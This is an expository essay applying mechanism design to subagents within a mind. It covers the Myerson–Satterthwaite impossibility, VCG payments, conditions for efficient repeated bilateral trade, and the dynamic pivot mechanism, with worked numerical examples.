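# Repeated Interaction and Dynamic Mechanisms Among Long-Lived Subagents

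## Subagents with private information and the limit on one-time bargains

A subagent is a part of a larger agent that has its own preferences and acts on them. Economists routinely treat firms, households and governments as groups of subagents. Some researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, treat a single mind the same way. A person deciding how to spend an evening might have one part that wants to finish a report and another that wants to sleep, and whether the person acts sensibly as a whole depends on how the two parts resolve the conflict. Mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies joint decisions among parties with private information, offers tools for this problem. Its best-known result about two parties is a negative one about one-time bargains.

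### Why model a mind as a committee

The usual argument for treating a system as one agent with one utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) rests on coherence theorems, which show, roughly, that a system which maximises no utility function either wastes resources or lets others exploit it. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) identifies a gap in this argument. An eater might refuse to trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, and also refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni. This eater isn't indifferent, since an indifferent eater would swap back and forth for free. No utility function over toppings describes these choices, yet nobody can drain money from the eater, because the eater never trades in a circle.

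A committee of two can describe these preferences. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto a change of pizza. Wentworth argued that some committee of this kind fits any preferences without cycles, and that a finite number of members is enough when there are finitely many outcomes. His main real example was a financial market. Wealth moves between traders as prices move, and the market's later behaviour depends on which traders became rich, so no single utility function fits the whole market. Human behaviour also depends on its past, and Wentworth conjectured that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like one. He left uncertainty out of the argument.

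In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and a co-author retracted much of his argument from four years earlier. They argued that a committee whose members hold vetoes passes up gains those members would want. In one example, John and David share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't go from mushroom to pepperoni via anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only net change is less mushroom and more pepperoni. Once no such contract is left to sign, the committee behaves like a single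 utility maximiser.

If this is right, subagents have a reason to merge. But the argument makes a brief exception for a "bargaining breakdown", and in its example both diners' utilities are known. Subagents may not know each other's utilities, and a subagent that reports its own can lie. The question is whether subagents can still act as one efficient agent under these conditions.

### Types, mechanisms and the constraints on them

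Ann owns a car, and her neighbour Ben would like to use it on Saturday. A type is what a subagent privately knows about its own value or cost at a given time. Ben's type is how much he needs the car this Saturday, and Ann's is how much trouble it would be for her to go without it. A mechanism is a rule that turns their reports into a joint decision and payments. For example, both write down a number, and if Ben's is higher, he takes the car and pays Ann the average of the two. A payment like this, in money or in anything else that both value equally, is a transfer. The first-best is the outcome that maximises total value when all types are known, which here means that Ben drives on exactly those Saturdays when he needs the car more than Ann does.

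The averaging rule does not achieve that. Ben can lower the price by understating what the car is worth to him, Ann can raise it by overstating her trouble, and on some Saturdays the two exaggerations prevent a loan that would have helped both. A mechanism is incentive compatible when reporting truthfully is each subagent's best choice. If Ben's price were whatever Ann wrote, Ben would have no reason to understate his number, but Ann would have a reason to inflate hers.

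Ann can also refuse to trade and keep her keys. The participation constraint requires each subagent to expect at least as much from staying in the arrangement as from leaving it. It applies after Ann knows what her Saturday looks like, so it must hold for every type she might turn out to have. Budget balance requires that payments need no outside subsidy, such as an aunt adding to what Ben pays. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) distinguishes three versions of budget balance, which differ once the neighbours trade every week. Under ex ante balance, the aunt may advance money as long as she expects, at the start, to break even over the whole arrangement. Interim balance requires that, at every later point, she expects to at least break even from then on, so that she never wants to quit. Ex post balance excludes her, and Ann receives exactly what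 Ben pays every Saturday.

Describing weekly dealing takes three more terms. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a subagent puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, Ben treats £10 of benefit next Saturday like £9 today. Persistence describes how types change over time. In a simple example from *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* (Skrzypacz and Toikka, 2015), a type stays the same from one period to the next with probability γ, and otherwise a new one is drawn at random. γ is close to 1 if Ben wants the car for a regular weekend job and close to 0 if he wants it for odd errands. Continuation value is what a subagent expects to gain from the rest of the relationship, and it is why Ann might not drive a hard bargain over one Saturday when she hopes to lend Ben the car for years.

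### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

With a single Saturday there is no future to draw on. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who may want it. Giving the object up costs the seller c, and having it is worth v to the buyer. Each knows their own number and regards the other's as a random draw. The theorem assumes that:

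- the two draws are independent;
- each draw has positive probability density all along some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so that neither side can be sure whether trade is worthwhile;
- both sides are risk neutral, and an extra unit of money is worth the same to them however much they have.

Under these assumptions no mechanism is efficient, incentive compatible, acceptable to every type and free of outside subsidy all at once.

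The result covers every bargaining procedure the two might use, including haggling, sealed bids and alternating offers, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their types in confidence, work out what each would have done in that game, and carry out the outcome. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which contradicts the equilibrium. It is therefore enough to prove the result for procedures in which both parties report truthfully to a mediator.

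Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the theorem with integrals over the two distributions. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, reach it by something closer to bookkeeping. They start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, which makes an efficient decision on the basis of the reports and then charges each party for the effect of its presence on the others. As Levin (2009), in *VCG Mechanisms*, writes the formula, party i pays

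(the others' best total value without i) − (the others' total value in the decision actually taken),

plus, if the designer likes, an amount that does not depend on i's own report. The party is left with its marginal contribution to the total, up to that amount.

In a sale, the buyer takes an object worth c to the seller, so the buyer pays c. The seller provides something worth v to the buyer, so the seller receives v. Both then do best by reporting truthfully. Each side's report affects only whether a trade happens, not the price that side pays or receives, and each wants a trade exactly when v is above c.

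Suppose v is 0.7 and c is 0.4. The buyer pays 0.4 for something worth 0.7 to them, and the seller receives 0.7 for something worth 0.4 to them, so each gains 0.3. But the trade creates only 0.3 of value in total. Because VCG gives each side the whole gain, someone outside must put in the missing 0.3.

An entry fee does not solve this problem, because the types with the least to gain would not pay it. If v and c range over the same interval, a buyer with the lowest possible value almost never trades and expects no gain from the mechanism, and the same is true of a seller with the highest possible cost. Any fee would drive both types away, and because types are private, the mechanism cannot exempt these two and charge the rest.

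No other efficient voluntary mechanism can avoid the deficit by promising traders less than VCG does. Krishna and Perry show this with a lemma on payoff equivalence, which says that two incentive compatible mechanisms that make the same decisions give every type the same expected payoff, up to a constant. A buyer with a slightly higher value can always copy the report of a buyer with a slightly lower one, so expected payoffs must rise with v at a rate equal to the chance of trading. The decision rule fixes that rate and leaves only the starting level free, which the participation constraint keeps from going below zero for the worst type. VCG already gives the worst type exactly zero, so it collects as much as any efficient voluntary mechanism can, and since it still runs a deficit, every such mechanism must. The same argument works when the two intervals overlap only in part, though the worst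 types may then expect slightly more than zero.

### A worked example

Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c each be uniform between 0 and 1. The seller's cost is below v with probability v, so under an efficient rule the buyer's payoff has slope v and equals v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By symmetry, the seller's payoff is (1 − c)²/2 and also averages 1/6. Truthful reporting therefore requires expected payoffs totaling 1/3, but the expected first-best gain is only 1/6. The shortfall of 1/6 is the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

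Without a subsidy, the two can get at most about 84% of the first-best gain. Suppose the mechanism allows a trade only when v exceeds c by at least some margin k. A buyer with v above k then trades with probability v − k and must receive an expected payoff of (v − k)²/2, which averages (1 − k)³/6 over all buyers. The seller must receive the same average, so the two payoffs total (1 − k)³/3. The trades that still happen are worth (1 − k)²(1 + 2k)/6. This covers the payoffs when 2(1 − k) ≤ 1 + 2k, so k must be at least 1/4. At k = 1/4 the gain is 9/64, and the two payoffs use up all of it. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rule does better without a subsidy.

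Ordinary bargaining can reach this optimum. Myerson and Satterthwaite point to a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had analysed, which uses the same averaging rule that Ann and Ben tried. In equilibrium the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when v is at least c + 1/4. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.48, the seller asks about 0.52, and they lose a gain of 0.2. Trade happens in 9 cases out of 32, but would happen in 16 if it were efficient. The share of value lost is far smaller than the share of trades lost, because the trades that fail are those with the smallest gains.

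A cruder method is to post a price of 1/2 and let either side refuse. Neither side has a reason to lie, because reports do not affect the price. Trade happens when v is above 1/2 and c is below it, which is a quarter of the time. The average gain from those trades is 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the first-best. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that well beyond the uniform case, if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any fixed price between the two medians secures at least half of the first-best gain. He also found that the share of the gains lost to private information tends to be largest where the gains are small.

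More trades are lost if a third party runs the exchange for profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that such a broker would block every trade with a margin below 1/2.

| Rule (v and c uniform on 0 to 1) | Trade happens when | Expected gain | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best, needs a subsidy | v > c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best feasible mechanism | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v > 1/2 > c | 1/8 | 75% |
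| Profit-seeking broker | v ≥ c + 1/2 | 1/12, half of it the broker's | 50% |

Under these assumptions, then, two subagents in one mind who strike a one-time bargain would still act together when the gain is large, but would fail to when it is slight.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The impossibility result depends on its requirement of positive density along an interval. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with equal chance. A posted price of 2 is then efficient, voluntary and balanced, since the only worthwhile trade is between cost 1 and value 3, and both sides accept it. But if even a little probability is spread over all costs from 1 to 4 and all values from 0 to 3, no voluntary, balanced mechanism is efficient. A model of a mind in which each subagent is either "keen" or "not keen" may therefore miss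 the problem.

McAfee lists other ways around this limit. With many buyers and sellers, the loss per trader shrinks towards zero. If the parties can divide the good, efficient exchange is sometimes possible. If types are correlated, one side's report carries information about the other's type, so the mechanism can tie a participation charge to that report and recover nearly all of what the parties would otherwise earn from private information. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two privately informed parties can also trade efficiently if risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough.

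Whether efficient voluntary trade is possible also depends on who owns the object at the start. The theorem assumes that one side owns all of it. When each side begins with half, efficient trade becomes possible, because a party who may end up either buying or selling has less to gain from exaggerating in one direction. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties trading two assets and find that the answer again depends on initial ownership. It is unclear which starting point fits a mind. The car example fits if the part that wants sleep controls the evening by default, but if neither part does, the theorem may overstate how hard it is to bargain efficiently.

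### Giving up one constraint

Under the same assumptions, dropping any one of the three constraints makes the first-best achievable again. Budget balance is the simplest to drop because VCG then works without modification, but in the uniform example an outsider has to contribute 1/6 on average.

Without the participation constraint, the parties can fund the incentives for honesty themselves. Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed a mechanism that pays each party the expected effect of its report on the others, who fund that payment. In one version for the uniform example, the parties trade whenever v exceeds c, and the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not they trade. A buyer who reports r expects vr − r²/2 minus a constant, which is highest at r = v, so the buyer does best by reporting truthfully. The payments balance exactly. But a buyer with v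 = 0 expects to lose 1/12, and every buyer with a value below about 0.41 would do better not to take part.

Those buyers are a problem because they know their types before they decide whether to sign. If both sides had signed before learning their types, each would have expected to gain 1/12 and would have agreed. Repeated dealing can help partly because a subagent that knows its value today does not yet know its value next month.

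The last constraint to drop is truthfulness, which is unnecessary if the parties can see each other's types. They can then trade at the midpoint between v and c whenever v is higher, which is efficient, voluntary and balanced. The difficulty is making types visible. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that the ability to prove types may not be enough. In their example, a country could avert a war by letting inspectors verify its army's strength, but it refuses because the inspectors would also discover its weak point, and the war goes ahead.

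Their remedy is conditional disclosure. Each party commits in advance to a device, such as a computer program that reads the other party's program. The device reveals its owner's type only to a counterpart who has committed to the matching device, and it punishes anyone else while keeping the type hidden. With such devices, every efficient outcome that leaves each type at least as well off as it would be under punishment is an equilibrium, whether or not the parties would have reported their types truthfully. However, a subagent that can only assert its value, not prove it, cannot use these devices.

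## How repeated dealing loosens the limit

Suppose Ann and Ben expect to deal every Saturday, and each knows their own type for this Saturday but not for later ones. A party with nothing to gain this week still expects to gain in later weeks, so it will pay to keep dealing. Those payments can fund rewards for honesty that the parties couldn't fund in a one-time bargain.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best one-time mechanism always secures at least half of the first-best gain, so repetition can at most double what the parties get. In the uniform example, the best one-time mechanism already secures 84% of the first-best gain, so repetition can add at most 16 percentage points.

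### Paying to stay

Suppose Ben's value for the car and Ann's trouble in lending it are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £60, and both are drawn afresh every Saturday. This is the earlier uniform example in pounds, and the first-best gain averages £10 a week. If Ann and Ben run the VCG mechanism every Saturday, each receives the whole gain, so Ann's aunt has to add £10 a week on average.

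With δ = 0.9, an expected £10 every week from today onwards is worth £100. On Ben's worst possible Saturday, the car is worth nothing to him and he gains nothing, but later Saturdays are still worth £90 to him. Ann is in the same position on a day when lending would cost her £60. The aunt can therefore charge each of them £90 on the first Saturday for the right to take part from then on, and neither will refuse, whatever their types. She collects £180 against an expected outlay of £100 and can hand back the spare £80 in equal shares. The fee doesn't depend on anyone's report, so it gives nobody a reason to lie.

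The parties could also pay in instalments. *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations* (Athey and Miller, 2007) describes a mechanism in which each side pays half the average gain every period, which here is £5 a week. On his worst Saturday Ben pays £5 and gets nothing for it. He still pays because refusing would end the arrangement, and he would lose future Saturdays worth £5 each to him after the fee, or £45 in total at δ = 0.9. Ben would report truthfully even if he had already seen Ann's number, which makes the mechanism fairly robust to snooping.

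All this depends on the same two parties meeting again. In *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest*, Ma, Song and Tong (2026) say that patience overcomes the one-time limit when the same traders deal repeatedly. In their model, however, a platform serves a new buyer and a new seller every round, so no trader has future trades to lose. The platform can carry profits forward to pay for later subsidies, but Ma and colleagues compare its performance with the best fixed price, not the first-best.

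### When the fees are large enough

Skrzypacz and Toikka turned this argument into an exact condition. Let Y be the average first-best gain per period, with later periods discounted:

Y = (1 − δ) × the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of δᵗ × max(vₜ − cₜ, 0),

where vₜ and cₜ are the buyer's value and the seller's cost in period t. Before anyone learns anything, the expected value of Y is E[Y]. Once the buyer knows its first type, it has its own expectation of Y, which is lower if that type is bad, and the same goes for the seller. Efficient, voluntary, unsubsidised trade is possible exactly when

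E[Y] ≤ the buyer's worst-case expectation of Y + the seller's worst-case expectation of Y.

The left side is the deficit that a repeated VCG mechanism runs. The right side is the most an outsider can collect in entry fees without driving away any type. If the fees cover the deficit, the mechanism works.

The converse holds because, as with a single bargain, payoff equivalence implies that no other efficient voluntary mechanism can collect more than VCG with the highest acceptable fees. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that payoff equivalence carries over to repeated trade as long as later types do not depend too sharply on what a party knows at the start. If VCG still runs a deficit with these fees, that deficit is the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

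The condition remains necessary even if an outsider extends unlimited credit, both parties bind themselves to a lifelong contract, and neither ever sees the other's reports or the payments. But it holds automatically if only one side has private information at the start, even if both acquire some later.

The budget balances only ex ante here, so the aunt may have a large deficit at any moment, but Ann and Ben are willing to stay in every week. The same condition also allows Ben's payments to Ann to balance exactly every Saturday if the two decide only once, at the start, whether to take part. It does not guarantee both exact balance and willingness to stay every week. No condition can if the last Saturday is known in advance, because that Saturday is again a one-time bargain. Athey and Miller's bounded credit account and Lamba's period-by-period results concern the harder problem of achieving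 both.

### Types drawn afresh each period

Suppose that types are independent from one period to the next, that both sides draw from the same range, and that the relationship has no fixed end. Write G for the average gain per period. The worst type gains nothing today and expects G in every later period, so its expectation of Y is δG. The same holds on the other side, and the condition becomes

2δG ≥ G, or δ ≥ 1/2.

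Athey and Miller had already proved this threshold with their instalment mechanism. The threshold does not depend on the shape of the distributions. It is met when the discounted future is worth at least as much as one average period today, as it easily would be for most people who deal weekly.

If the parties know when their dealings will end, they must be more patient to trade efficiently, but the extra patience required shrinks quickly as the number of meetings grows. If they will meet exactly T more times after today, the same reasoning requires δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1. With two meetings in all, only parties who don't discount the future can trade efficiently. With three meetings, δ must be at least 0.62, and with four, at least 0.54.

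Larger groups need more patience. For n subagents making a joint decision, Skrzypacz and Toikka's condition requires the n worst-case expectations to add up to at least n − 1 times the expected total gain. For example, a project might not be worth doing in any period when at least one subagent has its worst type. If types are drawn afresh each period, every worst-case expectation is then δ times the expected total gain, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three subagents and 0.9 for ten. The requirement is milder if the others can still achieve something when one subagent has its worst type.

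### Types that persist

Ben's reasons for wanting the car may last for months. In the simple model with persistence γ, a buyer who starts with the worst type still has it after t periods with probability γᵗ and gains nothing in that case. With probability 1 − γᵗ the buyer has had at least one fresh draw and expects the usual G. Discounting and adding up the periods gives a worst-case expectation of

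G × δ(1 − γ) / (1 − δγ).

If both sides have the same persistence, the condition requires twice this amount to be at least G. That gives 2δ(1 − γ) ≥ 1 − δγ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 / (2 − γ).

This formula is the condition worked out for the symmetric case. Skrzypacz and Toikka's own inequality is more general and allows the two sides to differ.

| Persistence γ | Average wait for a fresh draw | Smallest δ for efficient trade | Share of the deficit that fees cover at δ = 0.9 |
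|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 period | 0.50 | 180% |
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 0.67 | 164% |
| 0.9 | 10 periods | 0.91 | 95% |
| 1 | never | none below 1 | 0% |

Moderate persistence in types does little harm. Even when types last ten periods on average, parties with δ = 0.9 only narrowly miss the threshold, and a subsidy of about 5% of the gain would make up the shortfall. But if types never change, a party with the worst type expects no future gains and won't pay any fee, so the limit on a one-time bargain applies however long the relationship lasts.

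The general inequality requires the geometric average of the two sides' chances of a fresh draw to be at least (1 − δ)/δ, so frequent changes in one side's type can make up for persistence in the other's. If Ann's and Ben's types both have persistence 0.9, the smallest workable δ is 0.91. If Ben's type is instead redrawn every week, it falls to 0.76. If either type is completely fixed, the average is zero and no δ below 1 satisfies the inequality.

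Skrzypacz and Toikka prove more broadly that persistence makes the condition harder to meet, provided that a higher type today makes higher types more likely tomorrow. They also give an example where this proviso fails. Two parties meet twice, with types uniform between 0 and 1, and whoever has type x at the first meeting has 1 − x at the second. A buyer with a value of 0 today knows that tomorrow's value will be 1, so the lowest type no longer has the worst prospects. Working through the condition gives a threshold for δ of about 0.27, whereas two meetings with fresh draws require δ = 1. The difficulty therefore arises when a party's type today leads it to expect a long run of bad periods, not whenever types are predictable.

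### Patience and frequency

Dealing daily instead of weekly would not necessarily solve the impatient neighbours' problem. It raises δ, because the next loan comes sooner, but it also raises γ, because Ben's circumstances have less time to change between loans.

To separate the two effects, let the parties discount payoffs at rate r per year, let fresh draws arrive on each side at rate λ per year, and let Δ be the time between deals. Then δ = e^(−rΔ) and γ = e^(−λΔ), and the condition δ(2 − γ) ≥ 1 becomes

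e^(rΔ) + e^(−λΔ) ≤ 2.

If λ is no greater than r, the left side is at least e^(rΔ) + e^(−rΔ), which exceeds 2 for every positive Δ. Efficient trade is then impossible however often the parties trade. If λ is greater than r, the condition holds when the deals are close enough together in time.

Skrzypacz and Toikka's own frequency result allows the buyer's and seller's types to change at different rates, λ_B and λ_S. They find that, in the limit as dealing becomes ever more frequent, efficient trade is possible if and only if √(λ_B λ_S) ≥ r. More frequent dealing always brings the parties closer to the threshold, but they can't reach it if types change too slowly. The result agrees with the symmetric example except in the borderline case λ = r, where the inequality holds in the limit but fails at every actual frequency.

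Suppose types change once every twenty years on average (λ = 0.05) and the parties discount at 10% a year (r = 0.1). The fees then cover 63% of the deficit if the parties deal once a year, and 67% if they deal every week. At a discount rate of 4%, the fees would cover 109% of the deficit even with yearly dealing.

Many results in this literature hold "for δ close to 1", and Skrzypacz and Toikka warn that these are results about patience rather than frequent interaction. Subagents that interact many times a day may have a δ very close to 1 from one deal to the next, but this is poor evidence of efficiency unless their types also change quickly relative to their discount rate.

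The two limits also differ when types can be arbitrarily bad. Skrzypacz and Toikka consider values and costs that are normally distributed and drift back towards a long-run average. Some starting types are so bad that they take almost forever to recover, so both worst-case expectations are zero. Exact efficiency then requires a subsidy equal to the entire expected gain, however patient the parties are.

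Failing the condition rules out exact efficiency, but the loss may be small. The extreme types are very rare, and a mechanism can end the relationship permanently when someone reports one and let the parties trade efficiently otherwise. This gives up little value and greatly reduces the payments needed to induce honest reports. As the parties become more patient, the best unsubsidised mechanism approaches the first-best, but a gap remains if they only deal more often.

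### Private knowledge about the long run

So far each side has known how the other's type evolves, though not the type itself. But Ben may know that he'll rarely need a car this year, while Ann may not know this about him. He then has private information about the process that generates his types as well as about his type today, and the information about the process doesn't go out of date.

Skrzypacz and Toikka work out an example in which types are independent from week to week. Each side's type lies between 0 and 1, and its density is a straight line that may tilt towards high or low types. Only the party itself knows its tilt. A number a, between 0 and 1, describes how much the tilt could vary: at a = 1 everyone knows that the density is flat, and at a = 0 it could be as steep as a straight line allows. On average across the possible tilts the types are uniform, so the average gain is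 still 1/6. The most pessimistic buyer has a value of 0 today and the strongest tilt towards low values, and expects only (1 + a)/12 from each later period. The seller's worst case is the mirror image. The condition becomes

2 × δ(1 + a)/12 ≥ 1/6, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + a).

With a = 1 this is the familiar threshold of 1/2, and with a = 0.5 it rises to 2/3. With a = 0, no δ below 1 is high enough. In that case, the most pessimistic Ben and the most pessimistic Ann from the earlier example each expect £5 from each later Saturday instead of £10. The two fees together are worth δ × £10 a week, which is always less than the £10 deficit. Efficiency therefore fails however patient the parties are, even though their types in one week carry no information about the next.

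The probability of the extreme tilts doesn't matter as long as the overall distribution of types stays the same. The fee has to be acceptable to the most pessimistic possible party, so even a remote possibility that Ben is very pessimistic limits what Ben can be charged, however pessimistic he actually is. The same happens when the private information is about persistence. In another of the paper's examples, efficient trade is possible only if it would be possible when both sides are known to have their highest possible persistence. If both sides' types share a range and either side might be stuck at its worst type forever, the original impossibility result applies again.

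Skrzypacz and Toikka interpret the condition as requiring the parties' expectations to be sufficiently similar. Repetition helps to the extent that the parties know less about their future types than about their present ones.

The kind of private information also affects how an imperfect relationship develops. When exact efficiency is out of reach, the best mechanism again blocks trades whose gain is below some margin. In the examples with normally distributed shocks, if the private information concerns the starting type, this margin shrinks towards zero as the starting type loses its influence. If it concerns the long-run average and types are persistent, the first trade is efficient and the margin then grows. Two subagents who are unsure of each other's moods could thus expect their dealings to improve, but dealings between two who are unsure of each other's lasting priorities might get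 worse.

### Private knowledge of when one is ready

The entry fee works because a party that refuses it gets nothing. Garrett (2023), in *Ready to trade?*, questions this assumption. In his model, each side becomes able to join at a random date that only it knows, and remains able to join from then on. Before that date, it may be unaware of the offer or too busy to study a long-term contract.

An efficient mechanism must then admit latecomers, since some of them really have just become ready. Suppose Ben is ready in week 1, but the car is worth nothing to him that day. He can keep quiet, lose nothing, and turn up in week 2 as if he had just become ready. He'll join in week 1 only if the terms are at least as good as those he could expect by waiting. But the week 2 terms must also be generous enough to stop people waiting until week 3, and so on. Each later concession makes waiting more attractive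 at every earlier date, so the concessions accumulate back to week 1.

Garrett proves that they add up to so much that an outsider can do no better than run a separate one-time mechanism every week, each with its own entry fee. If the ranges of values and costs overlap at every date, each of these mechanisms runs a deficit, and so does the whole arrangement. In the example in pounds, the aunt would again have to put in £10 for every Saturday on which both neighbours are ready. No level of patience changes this, and persistence no longer matters. The result depends on nobody being able to sign before they are ready. If the parties could sign earlier, before they had any private information, an efficient mechanism could avoid the deficit.

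*Ready to trade?* (Garrett 2016), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the threshold of 1/2 can disappear when only the buyer's date of readiness is uncertain. If types are drawn afresh each period from a common range and the seller is present from the start, this uncertainty makes efficient trade without a subsidy impossible for every δ below 1. Such trade becomes possible again for patient parties if the ranges differ in the right way, for instance if the buyer's highest value is above the seller's highest cost, because even the seller with the highest cost then expects some gain.

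The threshold can fail even when everyone knows that both parties are ready on the first day, because it relies on a commitment to permanently exclude anyone who doesn't join at once. Garrett finds that if the mechanism instead starts efficient trade once both have joined, however late, efficient trade without a subsidy is again impossible for every δ. The commitment to exclude latecomers may be hard to believe, because if Ben turned up a week late, Ann would lose future gains of her own by turning him away, and both would have good reason to renegotiate.

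These results, like the one for normally distributed types, concern exact efficiency. For types redrawn each period, under standard assumptions on their distributions, the 2016 version also derives the best mechanism that breaks even in expectation. This mechanism blocks some worthwhile trades on the first date when both parties are present, but trade is fully efficient after that. The lost share of the total gain shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, but it can be large at any fixed δ below 1.

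## The dynamic pivot mechanism

The VCG mechanism that Ann and Ben run every Saturday treats each loan as a separate decision. This works because lending the car this week doesn't change what either of them will want next week. Many joint decisions do affect later ones. For example, a finished task doesn't need doing again, and a subagent that tries something out learns what it is worth. In these cases, a payment that covers only today's inconvenience to the others is the wrong amount. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, derived a payment that also accounts for the decision's effects on later periods.

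### The payment rule

A centre collects the reports, makes the decisions and handles the payments. Each period has four steps:

1. Each subagent i reports its current type θᵢ, which covers everything i privately knows about its values now and how they are likely to develop.
2. The centre finds the plan with the highest expected total value for everyone, now and later, and carries out the plan's first decision, a*.
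3. For each i, the centre also finds the best plan for the others if i were absent from now on. The first decision of that plan is a*₋ᵢ.
4. Subagent i pays the cost that its presence today imposes on the others, now and in later periods.

Let θ stand for everyone's current types and θ′ for their types next period. W(θ) is the expected total value of the plan in step 2, with value s periods ahead weighted by δˢ. W₋ᵢ(θ) is the total that the others could expect from the plan in step 3. The marginal contribution of i is the difference:

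Mᵢ(θ) = W(θ) − W₋ᵢ(θ).

This figure covers the whole future. The part that belongs to today is the flow marginal contribution,

mᵢ(θ) = Mᵢ(θ) − δE[Mᵢ(θ′)],

where E is the expectation over next period's types, given today's types and the decision a*. A subagent that ends every period with mᵢ gets Mᵢ in total, so the centre charges whatever leaves i with exactly mᵢ. If today's decision is worth vᵢ(a*, θᵢ) to i, the payment is

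pᵢ(θ) = vᵢ(a*, θᵢ) − mᵢ(θ).

Substituting the definitions gives a form that doesn't mention i's own value:

pᵢ(θ) = (others' value today under a*₋ᵢ − others' value today under a*) + δ × (others' prospects after a*₋ᵢ − others' prospects after a*).

The others' prospects after a decision are the expected value of W₋ᵢ(θ′), which is what they could get from tomorrow onwards if i then dropped out. Subagent i therefore pays today only for the effects of today's decision. If its presence still makes the others worse off tomorrow, it pays for that tomorrow. When today's decision has no effect on the future, the second bracket is zero and the payment is the ordinary VCG payment.

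### Three tasks and one facility

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate the rule with subagents who share a facility that can complete one task per period. Suppose A, B and C each have one task, worth 10, 6 and 2, and δ = 0.9. The best plan takes the tasks in order of value, so

W = 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 2 = 17.02.

Without A, the other two could expect 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8, so A's marginal contribution is 9.22. A has nothing left to gain once its task is done, so its entire marginal contribution falls in the first period, and A pays 10 − 9.22 = 0.78.

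The second form of the payment shows why it is so low. Without A, B and C would start a plan today worth 7.8. With A present, they start the same plan tomorrow, so it is worth 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02 today. A pays for this one-period delay, (1 − δ) × 7.8 = 0.78. When B's turn comes, B pays 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 for delaying C by one period. C pays nothing because it delays nobody.

| Subagent | Value of task | Turn | Payment | Payment if each turn were a one-off sale | Marginal contribution at the start |
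|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | first | 0.78 | 6 | 9.22 |
| B | 6 | second | 0.20 | 2 | 5.22 |
| C | 2 | third | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |

In a one-off sale the losers would get nothing, so A would have to pay B's full value of 6.

Suppose B claims that its task is worth 11 in order to go first. B would then pay 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.18 for delaying A and C, and would be left with 4.82 instead of 5.22. B's loss of 0.40 equals the drop in the plan's total value, from 17.02 to 16.62.

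In this example, an ordinary ascending auction for each turn leads to the same prices. C will bid up to 0.20 against B, because losing only means waiting one period, and B will bid up to 0.78 against A for the same reason. But Bergemann and Välimäki show that such auctions can fail when one bidder has many tasks. Suppose A has a new task worth 10 every period, while B has a single task worth 6. A should always go first, which is worth 100 in total. In the auction, B would bid up to 6 every period until it won, so A would keep only 4 a period, or 40 in total, if it outbid B each time. If A instead lets B win once, B leaves and A has the facility for free from then on, which is worth 90. So A gives way, and the group ends up with 96. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, A pays only 0.6 a period for keeping B waiting and ends up with 94, so it has no reason to give way.

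### Why subagents report truthfully and stay

In the example, B's lie cost B exactly what it cost the group, and this holds in general. The terms in the payment that involve a*₋ᵢ add up to W₋ᵢ(θ), so if i's report leads the centre to choose a decision a, i pays

W₋ᵢ(θ) − (others' value today under a + δ × others' prospects after a).

Suppose that i expects to receive its marginal contribution from tomorrow onwards, which is W(θ′) − W₋ᵢ(θ′). Adding up i's value today, its payment and this future gain, the others' prospects cancel, and i's total payoff is

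(everyone's value today under a + δ × expected W(θ′) after a) − W₋ᵢ(θ).

The part in brackets is the group's total value, computed with i's true type. The last term doesn't depend on i's report. Subagent i therefore wants the centre to choose the decision that is best for the group, which the centre will do if i reports truthfully. So i can't gain by lying once and then reporting honestly. Because payoffs are bounded and discounted, i can't gain from a longer series of lies either.

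A similar comparison shows that no subagent gains by leaving. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that if subagent i leaves, it cannot return, and the centre then follows the best plan for the others. Subagent i still gets whatever that plan is worth to it. The centre could have followed the same plan with i present, so W is at least W₋ᵢ plus what i would get by leaving. Subagent i's payoff from staying, W − W₋ᵢ, is therefore at least its payoff from leaving. This holds after every history, because the comparison depends only on current types and no subagent owes anything from earlier periods.

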